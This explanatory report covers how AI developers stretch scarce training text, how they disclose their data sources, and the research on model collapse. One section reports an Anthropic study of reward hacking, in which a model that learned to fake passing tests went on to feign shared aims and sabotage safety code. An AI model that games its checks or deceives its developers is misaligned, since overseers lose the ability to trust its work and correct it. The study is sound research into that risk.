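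They then made two changes. First, they raised weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters toward zero and so makes it harder for the model to fit individual documents. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it every increase in model size helped. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that a tenfold increase in weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%, though it made training on fresh text slightly worse.

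The second change was to train several models separately, from different random starting points, and average their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the ordinary method would have with 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues got the more often quoted figure, 5.17, by extending their curves to infinitely many models of infinite size.

By the team's rule for setting the number of epochs, each of the five models would go through the text 16 times, which comes to about 11,000 times the computation of a compute-optimal run on the same tokens. No developer could afford that ratio on trillions of tokens, but on a few hundred million, the whole experiment costs a negligible share of a frontier budget. The method therefore suits small, valuable collections much better than the web as a whole. The team found similar gains at up to 1.6 billion tokens, but that is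 still thousands of times less than current training sets.

The team had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a single model of the same size on both the generated and the original text. The single model kept 83% of the benefit of using all eight and takes less compute to run. The generated text is synthetic, but the developer has a complete record of where it came from.

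The largest gain in the study came from mathematics. The team started from an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies scored 40.6% on three sets of problems, while a single copy trained in the original way on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The team describes this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, but part of it comes from better settings. A smaller batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates) raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the run on 73 billion tokens did not use the smaller batch size.

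Another approach changes what the model predicts. A standard model predicts the next token, while a masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The training program hides different tokens on each pass, so one document provides many different prediction tasks.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 standard ones on between 25 and 100 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, the standard models performed best after 50 passes over the text and the diffusion models after 500. The constant R\* in the repetition formula was about 500 for diffusion models, so 100 passes over the same text would train them about as well as one pass over 91 times as much new text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*,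 used more text and found a smaller advantage. Their diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion tokens about matched a standard one trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained a diffusion model and a standard one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python, and the diffusion model overtook the standard one.

Diffusion models need more computation than standard models, up to 16 times as much when every token is new, according to earlier studies. It is also not clear that the benefit comes from diffusion itself. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of it to the random hiding of tokens, and reports that standard models do as well or better with similar noise and stronger weight decay. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to standard models helped but did not close the gap. The choice of baseline probably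 explains some of the disagreement. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, an ordinary value that Kim and colleagues found much too low for large models trained on little text. If so, developers can get much of the gain with the standard models they already know how to build.

### Practice on tasks that a program can score

Reinforcement learning uses human text mainly for the tasks. Suppose a developer has 10,000 programming problems of 200 tokens each, or 2 million tokens of human text, with tests that check the answers. If the model tries each problem 64 times and writes 8,000 tokens per attempt, it produces about 5 billion tokens to learn from. In a common version of the method, training makes attempts that score above the average for their problem more likely, and those that score below it less likely.

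If all 64 attempts fail, they get the same score, so the comparison teaches the model nothing about that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on a model that can already solve a task some of the time. The model gets that ability from pretraining, mostly on human text or synthetic text derived from it.

Some systems for narrow domains have learned without human examples. Villalobos and colleagues mention AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned from geometry problems generated by a program. They consider generated data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where answers are easy to check, and are unsure whether it would work as well for ordinary language.

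Developers have moved a lot of computation into this kind of training, though few publish the amounts. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. Pretraining V3 had taken about 2.7 million chip-hours, so the later stage added between 5% and 6% to that total. Six months later, at the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computation as pretraining.

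Splitting computation evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning reduces the demand for text by only about 30%. With half of Grok 4's computation, a compute-optimal pretraining run would need 29 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion. If total computation grew fivefold a year and the split stayed even, this would delay the shortage by about five months. To delay it longer, developers would have to keep raising the share for reinforcement learning.

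### When models game the scoring

A program that scores attempts measures success imperfectly, and training rewards whatever gets a high score. A model asked to make a set of tests pass may fix the code, or it may find a way to make them pass without fixing it, which is called reward hacking. This is a quality problem in itself, because the user gets broken code. The safety concern is that the habit might spread to other behaviour.

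MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through synthetic documents that described them or through instructions in the prompt. One trick was to end the test program early with an exit code that signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones in which the tricks worked.

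The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When given programming work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so tests limited to chats would have missed the problem.

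Three remedies worked: stopping the cheating itself, using more varied situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With that instruction, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. This suggests that the model learned to misbehave more widely because cheating implied it was the kind of system that acts against its developers' wishes, and that permission removed this implication.

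The experiment does not show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and picked environments with known weaknesses. But it weakens the idea that traceable data is safe. Anthropic had built the environments, knew how they scored attempts and could have logged every attempt. The fault was in the scoring, and better records of where the training text came from would not have revealed it. A developer that replaces doubtful web text with reinforcement learning can trace its training data more easily, but takes on the risk of faulty scoring.

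### What stays scarce

If the 3.75-fold gain in data efficiency applied to the whole effective stock of text, a compute-optimal run would not use up that stock until it had 14 times as much computation, which is about 20 months of growth at the current rate. Enlarging models to the theoretical limit on fixed text is worth about 29 months of progress. The two gains don't simply add together, because both methods draw on the same computation and Kim and colleagues' gain already depends on very large models. Still, they put a general shortage of text closer to the early 2030s than to 2028, even without new sources. Both methods need more computation, which developers were already buying faster than they could find text to use it on.

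The case for reuse is stronger for small collections. Ni and colleagues note that medical records and text in less common languages often come to about half a billion tokens or less. A developer reusing a properly licensed collection of that size could get as much from it as from one several times larger, and would have less reason to add material of unknown origin. The developer would need to guard against the model memorising the text, especially medical records.

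None of these methods can supply facts that the text does not contain. Training a model forty times on last year's web teaches it nothing about this year, and averaging cannot recover a technical procedure that a company never published. Reinforcement learning suits work that a program can check, such as a proof or a piece of code, but it helps much less with advice to a grieving person or a report whose success depends on what a particular manager wanted. Developers can have another model score such work, but that model's judgement also came from training data. Simulated workplaces for office tasks need realistic content, which is one reason to buy the archives of real companies. Developers therefore still have reason to seek particular kinds of text, many of them private.

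## What developers disclose about their data sources

A shortage of good text may be moving developers toward private or poorly documented sources. A few years ago, such a change would have shown in what they published about their data. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the share of training text from every source. The rounded figures were 60% from Common Crawl, 22% from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. Meta published a similar breakdown for its first Llama model in 2023.

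By 2026 the leading companies listed only the categories of their training data in their system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. In the *GPT-5.6* card, OpenAI names public internet data, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. Anthropic describes the data sources for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in one sentence. Yet OpenAI says the mix of data matters for safety. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, it attributes part of the model's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data.

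### Pirated books and the cost of saying so

Meta's 2023 breakdown of its training data listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. Authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey, used that disclosure when they sued Meta a few months later. The lawsuit gave AI companies a new reason to withhold their sources, in addition to competition and safety, which OpenAI had cited in March 2023 when it withheld the details of GPT-4's data.

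Pirated books are the clearest early example of developers taking good text without permission. In his 2025 fair use order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, starting in 2021. He noted that the company could have bought books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive called a "legal/practice/business slog".

Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge Alsup held that this was fair use, the part of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He ruled on the pirated downloads separately from the training that followed.

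Judge Vince Chhabria took a different view in *Kadrey v. Meta*, two days after Alsup's order. Meta had talked to publishers about licences before turning to pirate libraries. Chhabria considered the downloads together with their purpose of training, and ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had not shown that the training harmed the market for their books. He did not decide a claim that Meta had passed pirated files to other people while downloading them. He also warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the authors have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, pointing out that courts already disagree.

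Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covers about 480,000 books and requires the company to destroy the files it downloaded. It does not require Anthropic to retrain or withdraw any model, and deleting the files does not remove anything a model may have learned from them.

Scarcity caused the piracy only in a loose sense. Developers valued books because the web had less good prose than they wanted, but shops still sold books. The companies lacked a quick and cheap way to clear the rights. The downloads also began in 2021, when training sets were a small fraction of their present size.

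Since then the records for books have probably improved. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins asked authors to opt in to three-year training licences for selected nonfiction titles, at $2,500 each, so a developer who trains on those books has the author's agreement. Some publishers now sell narrower rights. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that lets AI research products look up passages in its books but withholds the right to train on them. Lawsuits pushed developers toward books with better provenance, but also gave them a reason to disclose less about where their books came from.

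Even a court can struggle to get a full list of a developer's training data. In another copyright dispute, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used so few.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The summary is mainly meant to help people exercise their rights. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) single out intellectual property, copyright and data protection in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Even a summary that fully served those purposes could contain very little information useful to a safety researcher.

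Providers fill in a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The template has separate fields for public datasets, licensed datasets, other private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else. Providers must also list the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

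The template offers only three boxes for the amount of text: less than a billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A developer with 12.5 trillion tokens ticks the same box as one with 300 trillion, so the summaries cannot show whether demand is approaching Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text. Developers also don't have to give each source's share of the total. Open Future, an advocacy group that had proposed a stricter version, criticises the Commission in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures for size and composition.

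The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply (datos.gob.es, the Spanish government portal, 2025). The Commission could not enforce it for the first year, and few companies complied. Early in 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found summaries from only four providers, all for small or open-source models (ADAPT Centre, *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*). As of March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article on the website Tech Policy Press.

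Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

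The deadline prompted developers to publish many training-data summaries. The Dublin lab counted 39 on 7 August and has since found 80. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one.

### Three summaries read closely

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. It reports more than 10 trillion text tokens from Common Crawl, OpenAI's own crawler, partners, other private sellers, users of products such as ChatGPT, outside vendors and OpenAI's own models. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work, and it names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that wrote synthetic data.

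Other answers are harder to use. OpenAI ticks "other" rather than "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders, and describes "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. It describes the private datasets as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It also says its crawling began around March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. The date may refer to older web archives, but the company doesn't explain it. In its California statement, it says its data collection began around 2018.

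Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, covers most of the same categories. Anthropic does answer "yes" to the question about licensing. It uses chats and coding sessions from people who allow it or who send feedback, and it may use data from employees working with unreleased models. It also lists "acquired physical texts" under other sources. This fits the programme of buying and scanning books that Alsup held lawful, but Anthropic does not say how many texts it acquired or how.

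The template asks for the names of any commercially available models that produced synthetic data. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists types of model, such as large language models and speech-to-text models, without naming any, and adds that some of the data came from its own unreleased models. It describes its most important website sources by category, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites, and says their addresses include ones ending in .com, .org and .net.

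Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and seven later models that the company built on it. Gemini 3 Pro went on sale in November 2025, and the summary followed in July 2026. Google is a little more specific than its rivals about private datasets, which include educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics. It also uses chats with its Gemini apps, data it acquires or generates in its business, and data it gets directly from its workforce.

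The joint filing makes the synthetic data hard to trace because Google names the Gemini 3 family as the source of the family's own synthetic data. This makes sense if earlier models in the family generated training data for later ones, but outsiders can't tell which models generated data for which. The passage on filtering repeats wording from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. In its evaluation of *Gemma 4*, the AI Accountability Lab found that Google's summary for that model differs only minimally from the joint filing.

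None of the three companies discloses what share of its training data comes from any source. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Most providers named Common Crawl but left out the version. Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots, so without a version nobody can check whether a particular page was in the training set.

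The lab gives OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 gets a C and a D+, and Google's summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 both get a C+ and a C. The French developer Pleias gets an A+ for both, and Apertus gets an A and an A+. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because small teams that train on open data have fewer secrets to protect and fewer data sellers to name, but it shows that a summary can follow the template and be useful.

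### Open models give amounts

Developers who release their models' weights often describe the data more fully, though some of them keep the most important parts back.

| Developer and model | Source types named | Amounts or shares | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Web, licensed and private datasets, user data, synthetic data, physical texts | More than 10 trillion text tokens | Shares, websites, sellers, names of teacher models |
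| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Web, partner and private datasets, user data, synthetic data, vendor-made examples | More than 10 trillion text tokens | Shares, websites, partners and sellers |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Web, private datasets, user data, synthetic data, business and workforce data | More than 10 trillion text tokens | Shares, websites, sellers, differences within the family |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Nano | Web text, including two synthetic groups, code and specialised data | 25 trillion tokens, with a percentage for each category | Data that Nvidia has no right to redistribute |
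| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | The datasets themselves | 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining | Whether the original writers agreed |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Web text, code, mathematics, knowledge, rewritten text | 15.5 trillion tokens | Names of datasets, synthetic share |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | Web text, text extracted from PDFs, synthetic text | 36 trillion tokens, with "trillions" synthetic | Names of datasets, exact synthetic share |
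| K2 Team, K2-Horizon | Web crawls, reference works, patents, papers, chat logs, synthetic text | 15.1 trillion tokens, about two-thirds synthetic | What its teacher Qwen3 had trained on |

Moonshot and Alibaba let anyone download their models but not the text used to train them, and the Dublin lab's tracker has no EU summary from either company. Nvidia, the Allen Institute and the K2 Team give outsiders enough information to work out how much of the training data came from each kind of source.

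Meta, by contrast, now discloses less about its training data than it did in 2023, when it published a detailed breakdown. It published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Its EU summary for Muse Spark, a 2026 model, gives the amount of text as the same open-ended range as the other summaries, and the AI Accountability Lab graded the summary C and D+.

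xAI gets C for both measures for Grok 4.5. In August the AI Accountability Lab criticised a Grok summary because its section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. The omission does not prove that xAI failed to remove any, but that is one of the few places where the template touches directly on harmful content.

### California's law and the Transparency Index

California's AB 2013 has required developers since January 2026 to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer in the state, including systems released since 2022. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any purchase or licence, personal information, and the use of synthetic data. It contains no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it under its unfair competition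 law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems at once. In it, OpenAI says that its datasets hold "trillions of tokens", that some of the data may be under copyright, and that some may include personal information, but it doesn't name any datasets or partners. The summary wouldn't help anyone compare two of OpenAI's models, although California defends the law partly as a way to help people compare systems.

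xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government reports in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. California replies that it asks only for factual, high-level descriptions of a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In a brief supporting the state, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that rules requiring accurate information about commercial products should face a relaxed constitutional test.

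A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. The appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so developers must still comply. xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. If that is right, scarcity might reduce disclosure even if developers keep using the same sources, because a good source is worth more to the developer that finds it when good text is scarce.

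Stanford researchers produce the most systematic comparison of companies, scoring developers' transparency on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies were most opaque about.

Part of the fall may come from changes in the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added companies, introduced new indicators on how developers acquire data, and made several old indicators stricter. The index also does not measure compliance with the EU's rules. IBM leads it by a wide margin, yet the Dublin lab lists four IBM models as missing an EU summary.

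### What the documents cannot settle

The range of sources has widened. OpenAI listed only web pages, books and Wikipedia for GPT-3 in 2020. For GPT-6 Astra, it also lists private datasets, partner archives, user data, vendors' work and synthetic text. An exercise written by a paid professional is easier to trace than an anonymous web page. A dataset from an unnamed broker may be harder to trace, or it may come with a full history that the developer keeps private. The wider range therefore does not establish a general move toward poorer records.

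For the leading closed models, public documents leave these questions unanswered:

- What share of the text came from each kind of source, and has that share changed? Parts of OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* match the later summary for GPT-6 Astra word for word, so comparing the two reveals no trend.
- Who sold the private datasets, and did the people who wrote them agree?
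- Which sources did the developer use in pretraining and which in post-training? A few million tokens would disappear among trillions in pretraining, but they could shape the model's behaviour if they were its examples of good answers.
- How many times did the model train on each source?
- Did the developer choose a source because it had run short of something else, or because it wanted a new ability?

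Without these answers, nobody outside the companies can measure any shift by frontier developers toward less traceable data. The private datasets in the summaries could reflect such a shift, but they could also mean only that a developer spent a tiny part of its budget on a few specialised collections.

### Why developers say they make synthetic data

Synthetic text is the only new source that developers regularly give reasons for using. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it generates data for domains, languages, tasks and formats in which specialised data is "comparatively scarce". Moonshot rewrote text for Kimi K2 because good human text was limited and it wanted the model to learn more from the text it had.

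In *NeMo Data Designer*, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built at Nvidia for generating datasets, including some that the company used for its Nemotron models. They write that real data may be scarce, costly, sensitive, dangerous or impossible to obtain, and that generating data gives a developer more control over its scale and composition. They also report that rewritten web text commonly contributes tens of billions to trillions of pretraining tokens, and that the supply of good human text for pretraining is not keeping pace with demand. They cite Villalobos and colleagues' forecast for the claim about supply, so it is not independent evidence that Nvidia itself had run short.

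These reasons affect provenance differently. Synthetic data can replace a private source, as when a hospital's records are plentiful but too sensitive to use and a developer generates imitations instead. It can also fill a gap that a larger web crawl would not fill, as when a company with plenty of ordinary text finds only a handful of conversations about a rare programming error.

K2-Horizon gives a rough test of whether a general shortage of text forced the developer to use synthetic data. The K2 Team had 6.75 trillion tokens of filtered text, but synthetic text left room for only about 5 trillion other tokens in the 15.1 trillion used for pretraining. The team could instead have filled the whole run by going through its filtered text a little over twice. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, that would have been worth about 14.8 trillion fresh tokens, a loss of only 2%.

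So the team was not generating text for lack of other training data, which fits its stated aim of supplying kinds of text that are rare on the web. A frontier company with a much larger training run might face a general shortage as well, but none has published figures that would show this.

Nvidia's tool also makes synthetic text easier to trace, because the developer describes each dataset in a settings file that records the prompts, the models and the checks on their output. Greco and colleagues note that rerunning the file may not reproduce the same text, because an outside company can change the model it provides. Readers could still learn from the file where the text came from, and a developer could publish the file without releasing the dataset.

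## Synthetic text and the loss of rare content

Synthetic text can come with better records than a web crawl, but that doesn't make it a faithful substitute for human writing. A model reproduces common things more reliably than rare ones, so the text it writes leaves out some of the rare content it learned. If a second model trains on that text and then writes the training text for a third, the omissions add up. Researchers call the result model collapse, although they disagree about how severe the loss must be for the term to apply.

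### How a rare fact disappears

Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a side effect of a drug. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 10,000 new documents. On average, one of them will mention the side effect, but the chance that none does is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents would have no evidence of the side effect, so it could not restore the fact in the text it writes to train a third model.

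A fact that survives the first round can still disappear in the next. After ten rounds of 10,000 documents each, the chance that a fact with one initial mention has disappeared is about 84%. The average across many such facts is still one mention, because the few that survive appear about six times each on average. A rare fact therefore usually disappears, but occasionally becomes much more common than it should be.

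Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, identify this kind of sampling error as the main cause of collapse. They add that a model may be too simple for its data, as a single bell curve is for data with two humps, and that the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. A larger sample eliminates neither error. A more flexible model can reduce the first, but it can also copy the previous model's random errors more closely.

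Early collapse is the loss of rare cases. In late collapse, the output has little variety left and barely resembles the original data. In a chain that only copies from its own samples, late collapse is certain if the chain runs long enough, because an outcome that has disappeared can never return and eventually only one is left.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The effect is easiest to calculate for a bell curve. Draw n numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted curve is usually slightly too narrow, because it measures the spread of the numbers around their own average, and they always lie a little closer to that than to the true centre. If the fit divides the sum of squared distances by n, the expected variance (the square of the standard deviation) shrinks in each generation:

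E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) σ²ₜ.

With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰ times the original, or about 37% of it. On the original curve, about one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre. On a curve with the same centre and 37% of the variance, only about one in 1.4 million lies beyond that same distance.

Most chains keep less variance than this average, because a few chains with unusually high variance raise it. The median chain keeps only about 13% of the original variance. The centre of the curve also shifts, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation, so the last curve is both too narrow and in the wrong place.

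Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average variance, but the median chain still loses nearly two-thirds of its variance. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance eventually goes to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports 10,000 simulated chains for a similar case, which also lost their variety with high probability.

Bigger samples make the loss much slower. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by only 1% in 100 generations. If the first generation draws 100 numbers and each later one draws twice as many as the last, the total expected loss never exceeds about 2%. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis from Munich, gives a more general proof that the variance collapses unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stays in the training set. Both conditions matter for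 language models because developers have mostly enlarged their training sets over time and have no obvious reason to delete the old text.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

Much of the public worry about synthetic data dates from July 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues published their results in Nature. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with another 64. They trained the next generation on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations in each of five runs.

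Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, performance declined only slightly.

In one example, the prompt was about medieval church towers, and by the ninth generation the continuation had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Across the whole experiment, later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some text that the first model would almost never have produced. This unlikely text consisted of mistakes, which had replaced real rare content.

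The setup probably exaggerated the problem. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so even a perfect model would have written something less varied than Wikipedia. The team checked whether repeated phrases explained the result, but penalising repetition made the results worse, roughly doubling the perplexity. However, the models were very small by today's standards, and the most damaging version of the experiment discarded all the human text after the first generation.

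### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training successive generations of models. In one, developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. In the other, called replacement, each generation trains only on the output of the one before.

For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could calculate the answer exactly. Let c be the error of the first model, trained on real data. After n generations, the expected errors are

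- with replacement: c × n;
- with accumulation: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c.

After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 100, while accumulation has raised it by less than two-thirds. Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount of new noise to what it inherited. Under accumulation, the newest batch in generation i is 1/i of the training set, so its noise moves the fitted line by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The error therefore stays bounded, even though the share of real data still falls toward zero.

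They found the same pattern in small language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. Test loss rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. Accumulation gives later models more text to train on, so the team also tried replacing the old data with an entirely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly. The original data in this experiment was TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the benefit of keeping it did not depend on humans having written it.

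The results for images are less reassuring. When the team trained models on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but seemed to lose glasses and accessories, an example of how an acceptable average can hide the loss of less common details.

In more recent theoretical work, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only if the statistical model is sufficiently well behaved. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that developers need more human data than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that mixing in a small fixed share of human data is not enough.

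### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the disagreement is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions of model collapse:

- a catastrophic rise in average error, often without a definition of "catastrophic";
- any rise in average error compared with training on real data alone;
- average error that grows without limit over the generations;
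- variety that shrinks toward zero;
- a change in how quickly error falls as the amount of data grows;
- whole categories of data that vanish or blur together;
- rare data that vanishes;
- invented data unlike anything in the original.

The same result can count as collapse under one of these tests but not another. In one study of computer-generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it reported collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because they counted only error that grows without limit.

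Definitions can also shift within one paper. Shumailov and colleagues proved that a refitted bell curve ends up infinitely far from the original on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance comes from the drift of the curve's centre. The loss of variety adds only a limited amount, although the result sounds like a consequence of losing rare cases.

The most pessimistic result is strong model collapse. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued in 2024 that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. This can be true without being alarming. For example, if someone estimates an average from many measurements, and 1% of them come from an instrument that reads one standard deviation too high, the estimate will settle 0.01 standard deviations above the truth. More measurements from the same mixture will never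 correct that error, but with fewer than 10,000 measurements, ordinary noise is the larger problem. With unlimited clean data the error would shrink to zero, so the error from the mixture would be infinitely larger in relative terms, but the estimate would still be accurate enough for most purposes.

Some rare content can start disappearing at once, even though total collapse is a remote prospect. When each generation copies from samples of the previous one, the expected number of generations before only one outcome is left is proportional to the sample size times the entropy, a measure of variety, of the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that with a quadrillion tokens of text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a fact that appears about once per sample has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation, however large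 the sample is.

Schaeffer and colleagues similarly expect that the average error of models trained on accumulating data will not rise catastrophically, but that some rare data and some whole categories will be lost. They do not know how much will be lost or how fast.

### Rewritten web pages and invented textbooks

Most collapse experiments use tiny models in long chains, with each model trained on the previous one's output, but a developer planning its next training run needs to know what one round of synthetic text does to a reasonably large model. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, using over 100,000 GPU-hours.

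The human text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, produced two kinds of synthetic text. It made rephrased text by rewriting web pages, either in clear prose like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. It made textbook-style text by writing new chapters of about 450 tokens on topics taken from web pages, with explanations and often exercises. The team trained models on web text alone, on each kind of synthetic text alone, and on mixtures with one-third or two-thirds synthetic text. The team measured the models' loss on 14 kinds of English writing and a set of Wikipedia articles.

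| Training text | Result |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No better than web text |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Same loss as web text alone, 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets |
| Textbook-style text only | Clearly worse than web text, especially at small data budgets |
| Two-thirds textbook-style, one-third web | Worse than web text |
| One-third textbook-style, two-thirds web | Better than web text after about 20 billion tokens |

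The team trained about 400 more models with ten different proportions of synthetic text to find the best share more precisely. For Wikipedia-style rewriting, the best share was consistently near 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% toward 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbook-style text, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

Using a larger model to rewrite text helped only up to a point. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were better training text than those by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version did no better than the 8-billion one, and it did worse for Wikipedia-style prose. Adding synthetic text to unfiltered web text lowered the loss, even though the web text alone had the widest vocabulary and matched the test sets most closely.

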